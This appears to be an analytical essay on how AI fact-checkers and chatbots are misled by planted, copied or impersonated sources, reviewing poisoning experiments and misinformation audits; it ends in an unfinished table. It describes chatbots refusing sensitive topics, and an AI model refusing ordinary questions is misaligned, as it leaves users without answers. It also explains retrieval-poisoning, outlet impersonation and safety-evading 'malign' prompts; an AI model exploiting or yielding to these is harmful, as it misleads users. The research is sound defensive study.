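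These rates may be too high because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response. A model that mentioned the false answer to reject it would have counted as fooled. A stronger model may do that more often, which would make it look easier to fool than it was. The most successful attack on GPT-5.2 is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes it in one place as a direct assertion and in another as similar to an instruction. If it was an instruction, it worked far better than the planted instructions that Wu and colleagues tried on GPT-4o.

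Some attacks may work better on models that reason better. In *InceptionRAG* (2026), the planted documents mislead a model only if it connects them. The attack succeeded on 82–88% of questions with Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning. On one question set, it succeeded on 88% of questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% with the much smaller and older Llama 2 7B, which often failed to make the connection.

Retrieval mattered more in *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), which tested research agents based on Claude, Codex and Gemini with poisoned datasets. The attack fully succeeded in about half of 450 runs. When the prompt asked for a critical approach, the agents retrieved the poisoned data in 77% of runs, down from 91%. Part of their resistance therefore came from not retrieving the data rather than from recognising that something was wrong with it.

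In a November 2026 experiment, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir trained a small verification model on contaminated evidence but tested it with clean evidence (*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*). Its F1 score fell by as much as 46.9%, from 0.28 to 0.15, in a single run. Planted passages can therefore affect a model's verdicts even after someone removes them from the knowledge base, if the model has already trained on them.

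These laboratory rates may not hold for a fact-checker that searches the live web. Wu and colleagues gave the models plain text, without the publisher or date that a real system could use to judge a passage. The researchers also knew the exact claim in advance and put their passages straight into an offline copy of the knowledge base. A real attacker would have to publish a page, get a search engine to index it and outrank other pages on the subject. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) argues that attackers would struggle to gain the control over evidence that such experiments assume.

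That difficulty mainly lowers r, the chance of retrieval, which the offline tests held close to 1. If planted pages reached the model for 40% of the targeted claims and changed the verdict in 75% of those cases, the overall success rate would be about 30%. The model would still be as vulnerable as before on the claims where it retrieved a planted page.

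## How models judge which source to believe

A fact-checker on the live web, unlike the models in Wu and colleagues' tests, usually has the site's name, a date and perhaps a link to the story's original source. These details help only if the model weighs them sensibly.

### What a careful reader checks

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A Google search returned an article from Iran's Mehr News Agency supporting the claim and a BBC article refuting it.

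A careful reader would probably start with the publishers' records. Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets, flags Mehr as untrustworthy. The reader would then look at where each article got its information. Mehr was passing on someone else's report, whereas the BBC had a response from Pogba, the primary source on his own retirement, who called the story "total fake" and said he would take legal action. Dates matter too, because an article from the first morning could not have included his denial. If twenty more sites carried the story, the reader would want to know whether any of them had its own source. The reader would also check whether the story fit other known facts, such as whether Pogba played in France's next match.

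Professional raters follow a set procedure to judge a publisher's record. *MurkySky* (2025) describes how trained journalists at NewsGuard score each outlet on nine criteria, such as whether it avoids false content and clearly identifies advertising. They contact the outlet if it fails any criterion, and senior editors review the result. An outlet needs 60 points to count as reliable. Other people are less thorough. The annotators in Ge and colleagues' study still classed as trustworthy 69.8% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable.

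### What sways a model

How closely a page addresses the question strongly affects whether models believe it. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested models on real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and found that relevance affected their answers far more than stylistic features such as scientific references. This helps attackers, because a page written to support one false claim will be highly relevant to it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that models also tend to follow passages that agree with what they learned in training, information that appears often, and text written by language models.

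A publisher's track record affects models' judgments much less consistently. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two observers disagree about a detail, such as which cabinet holds a binder. One was right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight, which is no better than guessing between two options. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else, so a model that relied on track records would switch sides.

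When the observers' track records were swapped, GPT-6 Sol switched its choice every time. The swap changed the choices of Grok 4.3 by 73 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7 by 33, GPT-5.4 by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0. All five models could identify the observer with the better record at least 98% of the time when asked directly, so the models that ignored the records did understand them. Restating the facts in an organised list and adding a rule to consider each source's reliability raised the effect of the swap from 1 percentage point to 64 for Qwen3.5-27B, but did almost nothing for a smaller Qwen model.

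The position of a report in the prompt should not matter, but it also influenced some models. Qwen3.5-27B tended to choose whichever report came last, an effect of 44 points, while InternVL3.5-14B favoured the one that came first by 39. Order made no real difference to GPT-6 Sol, which also used dates almost perfectly, following a report when it described events after the last trusted record and rejecting it when it described events before. The same change in dates had an effect of only 25 points on Claude Opus 4.7. These scenarios state every date and track record in the prompt, so they are much easier to judge than a page of search results.

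Models respond to the kind of source named. Schuster and colleagues showed 13 open models two tables that conflicted on one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person, so the models could not answer from memory. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it less than 4% probability on average, although the tables held too little information to decide.

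Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found similar preferences for real publishers. They attached different outlets' names to news stories with the same meaning and asked 12 models which story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences that were similar across models. In a further test on real articles, the outlet's name influenced the choice more than the content did, and telling models to disregard the source had little effect.

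Models' preferences among sources are partly reasonable. When Khan and colleagues attached journal names to research papers, models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers and only 19% for computer vision. But the models used other credentials inconsistently. Some preferred sources with fewer followers, and a publisher's age could count differently depending on whether the prompt gave it in years or as a founding date.

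### Ten reports or one report ten times

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if the sources are independent. The usual way to work this out is with odds, where

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a reader initially gives the Pogba story a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and each report is twice as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false. Each independent report then doubles the odds. Ten such reports multiply the odds by 1,024, raising them to 256 to 1, or a 99.6% chance that the story is true.

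Ten copies of one report multiply the odds by 2 only one time, because once the original exists, the copies will appear whether or not the story is true. The new odds are 1 to 2, or a 33% chance.

A system that counts agreeing pages would treat ten copies of a story as ten separate reports and become almost certain of it, even if the story is probably false. Mass republication can therefore mislead the system even if no single page is very convincing. A story copied across all 97 Pravda sites deserves at most the weight of the original. If the original outlet would have printed the story whether or not it was true, its report shouldn't change the system's estimate of whether the story is true.

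Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could outweigh the models' usual preference for official sources. When a social media user's table conflicted with a government agency's, showing the user's table twice moved the models' answers towards the user by an average of 30 percentage points, and all 13 models then favoured the user. Two tables from different users had a similar effect (34 points). But when one table named both users, the effect was only 6 points and the models still favoured the agency. Repeating the text mattered much more than the number of people behind it, which is the opposite of what the odds calculation implies. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but often didn't remove it.

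Zhang and colleagues measured these effects separately in newer models. For each change, the table shows the percentage-point increase in how often the models chose the side it was meant to strengthen.

| Model | Same report repeated | Another messenger, same evidence | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
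| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

All five models responded most to separate evidence, as they should. Repeating a report made GPT-6 Sol less likely to accept it, while Claude Opus 4.7 still gave some weight to plain repetition. However, the prompts stated which messages came from the same observation. Copied stories on the web are often not labelled as copies, and translated or reworded ones are hard to recognise from the text alone. These results suggest that some recent models can discount copies when told about them, but they don't show that models can identify copies unaided.

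Some fact-checkers decide by vote. Ge and colleagues tested a method in which a model judged each passage separately and the majority set the verdict. They warn, correctly in principle, that this amplifies misinformation whenever most of the retrieved passages contain it. But their test gives little idea of how far copied passages would shift a vote, because its scores on 287 claims with conflicting evidence match those of a system that answered "yes" to only two, although 51 of them were true.

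### Rating news outlets by their language

A model can also use a publisher's record by rating the outlet itself. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B the homepage text of 2,302 news sites and compared their ratings with NewsGuard's. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the unreliable sites. They agreed less often on the reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini rated 33% of those unreliable.

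All three models rated reliable right-leaning sites as unreliable more often than they did reliable centrist or left-leaning sites. They also tended to overestimate the reliability of centrist and left-leaning sites. A fact-checker that relied on these ratings could discard accurate evidence from right-leaning sites and accept weak evidence from the others.

The researchers also asked the models for keywords to explain their ratings. For reliable sites the models gave terms such as "local news", "neutral tone" and "factual reporting", and for unreliable ones "sensationalism", "conspiracy" and "bias". They also picked out words from unreliable homepages, including "deep state" and the names of Trump and Biden. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), a later version of the study with six models, also concludes that the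 models may rely on word associations rather than checking anything. The researchers call this "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that comes from plausible wording. An article in Scientific American similarly reports that when judging headlines, people referred to outside facts and earlier events to explain their judgements, while the models' explanations reflected patterns in language.

A homepage reveals little about how an outlet corrects its mistakes, and NewsGuard's journalists, unlike the models, can call or write to ask. Declining to rate an unfamiliar outlet may be a model's best response. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, found that larger models did this more often than smaller ones. But if models give good ratings for calm wording, anyone planting a page can take advantage of it, because tone is much easier to fake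 than a long record of accurate reporting.

### RAGuard: when documents make verdicts worse

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, the benchmark that most directly tests misleading content. It contains 2,648 claims from PolitiFact, made by American presidential candidates between 2000 and 2024. The researchers left out the intermediate ratings on PolitiFact's six-point scale and reduced the rest to true or false, so about half the claims carry each label.

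The evidence came from Reddit, where searches for each claim returned 16,331 posts in total. GPT-4 then judged each claim using one post at a time. A post counted as supporting if GPT-4 reached the correct verdict (2,685 posts) and as misleading if it reached the wrong one (1,812). The other 11,834 were unrelated. GPT-4 mistook an opinion in one misleading post for a fact, and it missed that another described a different period from the one in the claim.

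The researchers tested eight models from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts when the models received no documents, the closest one or five posts from the whole collection, posts linked to the claim, or only misleading posts.

| Model | No documents | Closest post | Closest five | Linked posts | Misleading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 53.9 | 44.0 |
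| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 51.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 52.4 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 52.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 50.1 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 51.9 | 33.4 |

Every model was most accurate with no documents. With the five closest posts, accuracy fell by between 0.5 points (o4-mini) and 12.2 points (DeepSeek-R1), and the average fell from 65.0% to 60.4%. The prompts included a warning that the documents might be unrelated or wrong. With only misleading posts, average accuracy was 36.5%, which is 28.5 points lower than with no documents, and every model did worse than a coin toss. Zeng and colleagues report an average fall of 46.5%, but that figure is relative to each model's score without documents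 and appears to leave out OLMo-1B.

The result for misleading posts is partly circular, because posts were labeled misleading for causing GPT-4 to make a mistake. Labels from Claude and Gemini agreed fairly well with GPT-4's, so the posts were not misleading to GPT-4 alone. However, the scores with misleading posts and without documents may not cover equally hard claims, because only 788 claims had a misleading post, while the score without documents appears to cover all 2,648. Replies that fitted neither "true" nor "false" also counted as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy could have come from models declining to answer.

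The smaller losses with ordinary retrieval are therefore better evidence about normal use, but they too come from a collection made up entirely of Reddit posts. A person checking a candidate's claim about unemployment would look for official statistics, which RAGuard does not contain. By contrast, DeVerna and colleagues found that supplying PolitiFact summaries greatly improved accuracy. Whether retrieval helps or harms depends on what is in the knowledge base, and the models were poor at telling helpful material from harmful material.

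Scoring documents for relevance did not fix this. Corrective RAG, which scores documents and searches the web when the scores are low, got 37.2% right with Llama 2, compared with 50.6% for the same model without documents. People coped better in a small test on 64 of the claims. Two readers with little political knowledge improved when they saw the posts, and two experts did about equally well with or without them. Four people are too few to say much about readers in general.

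### Telling the model about the publisher

Ge and colleagues tested whether background on the publisher helps models weigh conflicting pages. They used fact-checked claims for which a Google search had returned pages on both sides, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. They gave the model each passage along with Media Bias/Fact Check's assessment of its publisher, if there was one. In another version, a language model searched for information about the publishers that had no assessment and wrote descriptions of them. The table shows macro F1 on the 287 claims when the model answered directly.

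| Model | No background | Expert ratings | Expert ratings plus generated descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen-2 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Mistral | 67.9 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

The background improved scores by 0.2 to 4.3 points. The paper's text reports a 10-point gain for Llama 3.1 on a larger set of claims, but its results table contains no gain that large for this model between matching prompts. Better instructions alone could achieve part of the improvement. Each model's best result with the background was only 0.5 to 2.6 points higher than its best result without it, across both sets of claims. Always answering "no" would have been right on 82% of the claims, which is more accurate than any system in the table above.

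Publisher background worked best when the model read it together with the passage. Filtering or ranking pages by credibility score was less effective, partly because the most credible page does not always address the claim. The gains may also have been small because these cases are hard. Four language-technology researchers who judged some of the same claims were right about half the time, whether or not they saw the background.

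### What chat assistants cite

Commercial assistants choose their own sources, and most of those sources are good. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. They worded each claim in six ways, three as a fact-checker might and three as someone who believed it might, and used the assistants' public websites as an ordinary user would. They rated the cited sites, mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, and left out sites without a rating.

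| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

The last column is much higher than the one before it because an answer can cite many sources. GPT-5 cited 20 on average (Perplexity cited six), so even if only 2% of its sources are poor, its answers will often include one.

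The war in Ukraine was one of the assistants' weakest subjects. They cited around 130 disinformation sources on it, about three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network. GPT-4o had the highest share of non-credible sources on this subject, at 4.6%. Across all subjects, 2.7% of its sources were non-credible when the user seemed to believe the claim, compared with 1.8% when the user wanted it checked.

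An assistant may cite a false story to debunk it, so a citation doesn't show that the assistant believed the source. Vykopal and colleagues therefore also compared the statements in each answer with the cited pages. Non-credible sources supported only 0.1% to 1.4% of statements overall. Qwen Chat seldom used such sources, but in answers that cited at least one, they supported about 60% of its factual statements.

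GPT-5 chose more credible sources when it spent longer reasoning. In the 58 of its 600 conversations that triggered its "thinking" mode, 85.8% of sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. The system decided when to use this mode, so differences in the questions may explain some of the gap. The results probably make all four assistants look better at choosing sources than they are, because every claim already had a published fact-check. GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited a fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations.

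### Borrowed names

A publisher's good record is useful evidence only if that publisher produced the report. In the audit it ran with NewsGuard, NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report by the French magazine Le Point, but the magazine had published no such report. Someone had made a video imitating Le Point, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it.

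Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no confirmation from the French or Ukrainian governments. By then, a reader had already seen the claim attributed to a real, well-known magazine. Searching Le Point's site for the report would have been a better check than looking up the magazine's reputation, which would only have made the false story more believable.

Khan and colleagues found that models often treated an outlet's name, web address and social media handle alike when these looked similar, which suggests why imitation could work on models more generally. They warn that impersonators could exploit this. Models could also fail to recognise a genuine source. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to other outlets 80% of the time when the prompt gave its name, but only 53% when it gave its real handle, @apfactcheck. A system that gives more weight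 to trusted publishers makes their names more useful to impersonators, so it also needs a way to confirm where a report came from.

Chatbots sometimes trace a claim to its origin. When NPR's researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited petition data.

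## How often public chatbots repeat false claims

ChatGPT's warning about the Taiwanese petition came from an audit that NPR and NewsGuard ran in mid-July 2026. In such audits, researchers ask public chatbots about stories they know to be false, then count how many answers correct the story, repeat it or do neither. The stories are already online and the chatbots run their own searches, so audits are closer to ordinary use than the offline experiments with planted passages. Auditors usually report a fail rate, the share of answers that count as failures, but they define failure in quite different ways.

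### Thirty questions about state propaganda

The test covered 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one that asked whether something had happened and a leading one that assumed it had and asked why. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex.

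NPR checked three things in each chatbot answer: whether it opened accurately or challenged the false premise, whether it analysed the premise or its sources correctly at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR counted an answer that did all three as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and anything in between as "muddled".

About three-quarters of the 180 answers were debunks. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 answers, or 7%, failed to challenge the story at all. That leaves roughly 33 muddled answers, which contain both the falsehood and some reason to doubt it. NPR also treats these as a kind of failure, which makes the fail rate about 25%. Many of the disagreements between audits are about answers like these. The proportions are close to those in the earlier test of 63 fabrications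 from influence operations.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a first page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. Of 120 pages, 18 (15%) failed. This rule favors search engines, since a page passed if it had one sound link, even though a reader might never click on it. But the comparison covers only 15 stories, so a single story that all four engines got wrong under both questions would account for eight of the 18 failures.

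NPR collected 62 of the AI summaries that appear above search results, and they did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the story, while Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk it. DuckDuckGo's were in between. An average across AI summaries is therefore a poor guide to any one product.

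Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed responses still gave useful context and links. The rarity of the questions does limit what the test can show, although somebody who has just seen one of these stories may well ask about it. The objection about context and links is a dispute over how to code the responses. Google also said that it had updated some of the responses, and Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had passed to Microsoft. Repeating the test with the same questions would probably give better results, even if the products had not improved on other stories.

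### Full Fact's 39 errors

Since February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact have routinely tested ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models on the claims they are writing about. They ask each model a neutral question just before publishing an article and again afterwards. In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors. Full Fact does not give the number of answers it checked, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

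The published list has 39 entries, 33 from before an article came out and six from after. Many entries name more than one model, so counting each model separately gives 67 wrong answers. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 earlier entries and ChatGPT in nine.

Most of the errors concerned pictures and video. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane, and ChatGPT took a video game clip for real footage of Israeli missile defences. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, so a model may never have seen the picture. If it hadn't, it should have said that it couldn't see it. But the results are a poor guide to how the same models handle written claims.

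OpenAI and Google both complained that Full Fact had used the channel meant for software developers, which may behave differently from the consumer apps. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Two of them were, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears in seven of the earlier entries, was from Google's newest generation at the time. Google also said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. However, Google ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted it, by which time Gemini could presumably find Full Fact's own articles.

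Those articles often helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the correct answer after Full Fact published. Other errors persisted, and two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission, as real. Grok stopped repeating an invented quotation attributed to the New York mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then gave the false answer that he was not the mayor.

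Full Fact also found chatbots rejecting things that were true. Gemini 3.1 Pro described genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had made a promise about prescriptions. An audit that uses only false stories cannot detect these errors. A chatbot that answered "that is false" to everything would get a perfect score in the NPR test, and real models can lean towards that answer, as GPT-5.4 mini did on PolitiFact's claims.

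### Chinese chatbots and the meaning of a failure

In August 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of seven Chinese chatbots. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that the chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. According to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026), the test used ten claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had promoted.

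Lin and Blachez attribute the gap between Chinese and Western chatbots mainly to refusals. NewsGuard counts a refusal as a failure, and the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The gap therefore doesn't show that they repeat propaganda about twice as often as Western ones, although Mediaweek's headline has them "push pro-China propaganda to Western users". Such censorship is a defect in a fact-checker because it leaves users without an answer, but it doesn't misinform them as a repeated falsehood does.

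Counting vague or unhelpful answers as failures can greatly raise a chatbot's fail rate. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, DeepSeek had a fail rate of 83%, made up of 30% false answers and 53% vague or unhelpful ones, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's chatbot achieves 17% accuracy, trails Western rivals in NewsGuard audit*. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports that five Chinese models had a combined fail rate of 60% in English and Mandarin in July 2025. It lists the answer "Taiwan is a part of China" as false, though this is more a position in a dispute about sovereignty than a claim about whether an event happened.

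How often chatbots repeat a false claim can also depend on the claim's target. In a further test of pro-China claims, NewsGuard found that chatbots gave false information 35% of the time on claims about Taiwan and 20% of the time on claims aimed at the West.

### Did false answers really double?

The best-known figures come from audits that NewsGuard began in July 2024. Each audit uses a new set of ten false claims from the news, with three prompts per claim, so each chatbot gives 30 answers. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero.

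This looks less like a trend when other months are included. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* covers the first edition, and NewsGuard's June report (2025) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) give the figures for the summer of 2025. The table shows percentages of all answers. The debunk figures for the two Augusts were calculated by subtracting the other columns from 100%.

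| Edition | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 41 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 60 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

Comparing the two Julys would have shown false answers falling by a third. Each edition tests only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated under all three prompts would add ten points to the average. Swings of this size between months are therefore not surprising. In January 2026 the rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The decline in refusals is much clearer than any change in the rate of false answers.

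In the press release issued with its August figures, NewsGuard (2025) announced that the "average fail rate doubles". But under its wider definition, which also counts refusals as failures, the fail rate fell from 49% to 35%.

### What happens when chatbots stop refusing

Both statements can be true because a chatbot that refuses less often has more chances to be right and more chances to be wrong:

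share of false answers = share of questions answered × error rate among those answered

In August 2024, the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and repeated the false claim in about 26% of those answers, or 18% of all prompts. If they had answered every prompt with the same error rate, they would have repeated the false claim in 26% of cases, and debunks would have risen from 51% to 74%. In August 2025, they actually repeated the false claim in 35% of cases and debunked it in 65%. By this calculation, about half of the 17-point rise in false answers came from answering more prompts and half from a higher error rate.

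A higher error rate may not mean that the chatbots got worse at the same task, because the questions they used to refuse were probably harder and the audits tested different claims. NewsGuard blames web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent news but also exposes them to unreliable pages. This explanation is plausible because many false stories start in data voids, but the audits did not compare the same chatbot with search on and off.

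The Decoder notes that Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated nearly half of them a year later. Perplexity had no refusals in 2024, so a drop in refusals cannot explain its result. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* gives 2025 rates of 57% for Inflection's chatbot Pi, 47% for Perplexity and 17% for Gemini, up from 7%. Claude had the lowest rate, at 10%. Each percentage is based on 30 answers, so Claude's 10% is three answers and Gemini's increase is from two to five.

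Whether the chatbots of 2025 were more useful than those of 2024 depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, the 14-point rise in debunks outweighs the 17-point rise in false answers only when a false answer does less than about four-fifths as much harm as a correct one does good. Most people would probably prefer a refusal when the claim is a medical rumour or a report of an attack.

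### Neutral, leading and malign prompts

NewsGuard tests each claim with three prompts. One is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one poses as a "malign actor" who wants help producing misinformation. Some critics consider the last two unfair. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that they are "a feature, not a bug", because some users have an agenda and some propagandists use chatbots to write their material.

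Leading questions belong in an audit of fact-checking because people who have come across a rumour often believe it already. The BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues showed that a false premise can mislead chatbots that do well on properly formed questions. The malign prompt instead tests a chatbot's safeguards, since writing a propaganda article on request is different from telling a user that a claim is true. A chatbot that answered every neutral and leading question correctly but complied with every malign prompt would still have a failure rate of 33%.

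The coding rule is also strict. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a false claim and adds only a caveat urging caution. NPR would have called at least some of these answers muddled and left them out of its comparison with search engines.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells ratings of news sources and a catalogue of false claims, and promotes this data as a way to fine-tune AI models and give them guardrails. It also advertises made-to-order tests for developers. The company has launched its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, and on the page promoting it, the company describes rival models as "highly unreliable", with an average of 35% false answers on controversial news topics. That was the rate for August 2025, but a month earlier it had been 20%.

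NewsGuard chooses the claims, writes the prompts, judges the answers and sells a remedy, which is a good reason to want the prompts and answers to be public. Its figures may still be accurate. NPR did its own coding in July 2026 and got broadly similar results, although NewsGuard had supplied the stories and the fact-checks.

### Thirty-three per cent or five

The sharpest disagreement about audits concerns the Pravda network, a large group of copied pro-Russian news sites. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported how ten chatbots responded to prompts about 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%. These percentages are consistent with 450 answers, which would mean three prompts per story for each chatbot.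 NewsGuard presented the result as evidence of LLM grooming.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, found a much lower rate when it tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim. Gemini gave two-thirds of those 21 answers but was among the best performers in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, so a ranking from one audit may not hold in another.

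Alyukov and colleagues attribute the few failures to data voids. They also criticise NewsGuard's report, saying that it omitted the full prompts and coding scheme, relied on obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The figures in The Decoder seem to contradict the last criticism because they count debunks separately, though it might apply to answers that repeated a story with a caveat.

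The choice of topics explains only part of the gap. The three questions about famous falsehoods, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, were presumably easy. But even if all 21 failures came from the other ten questions, the failure rate on those would be only 6.6%. If all 21 came from the five questions taken from NewsGuard's own report, the rate on those would be 13%, still far below 33%.

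The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether a claim was true, required a yes or no, and then requested an explanation with links, which clearly invites a chatbot to check the claim. NewsGuard's standard method includes prompts that assume the claim is true and prompts that ask for help spreading it. The coding also differed, since the 5% covers only answers that confirmed the claim, and the later test left out six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots. Running both sets of prompts on the same chatbots on the same day would show how much each difference matters, but nobody has done this.

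Neither design can establish whether grooming works, because that would require knowing how the chatbots would have answered if the network had never existed. The network's sites only copy stories from other outlets, so even with a 33% rate, the chatbots may have found the false claims in the original stories. A 5% rate doesn't rule out grooming either, since safety training or published fact-checks could be hiding some of its effect. The links in the answers provide a little more evidence, but only about retrieval. Of the 34 answers that linked to the network, four used the link to support a false claim. About a third of the others presented the network's sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

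Gemini's verdict on the same question differed between runs 17% of the time on average, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots. NPR asked each chatbot each question only once, so it could not detect this kind of variation, and some of its 180 answers would probably have changed on a second try.

### Russian state sources in the answers

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, counted citations instead of false answers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that ISD questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages about the war in Ukraine. Of the 300 responses, 18% cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state. This category covered official channels, state media such as RT, and sites with ties to Russian intelligence or covert influence operations.

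The wording of questions also affected how often Russian state sources appeared. They were in 11% of responses to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for what ISD calls malicious ones. One neutral question was how European states support Ukrainian refugees. In the malicious version, the user posed as a journalist and requested sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. A chatbot that complies with such a request will almost inevitably search outlets that publish such stories, so part of the increase reflects the request itself. The language in which a question was asked made little difference.

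Citing a state source is not necessarily an error, since an answer about obstacles to peace talks might reasonably link to a Russian government statement if it identifies the source. NPR found that chatbots linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines did, a comparison missing from ISD's study. Citations that hide the origin of the material are more worrying. ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes in three languages, but through an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it.

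Only two links in the ISD study led to the Pravda network, whereas 8% of the answers in Alyukov's test contained a Pravda link. The most likely reason is that Alyukov and colleagues wrote several questions to match Pravda stories, while ISD asked about the war more broadly. Maristany de las Casas concludes that outsiders have too little data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

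### Why a fail rate is not an error rate for everyday use

The audits differ in almost everything that could affect the result. The March 2025 row in the table shows NewsGuard's audit as The Decoder reported it.

| Audit | Date | Systems | Material | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
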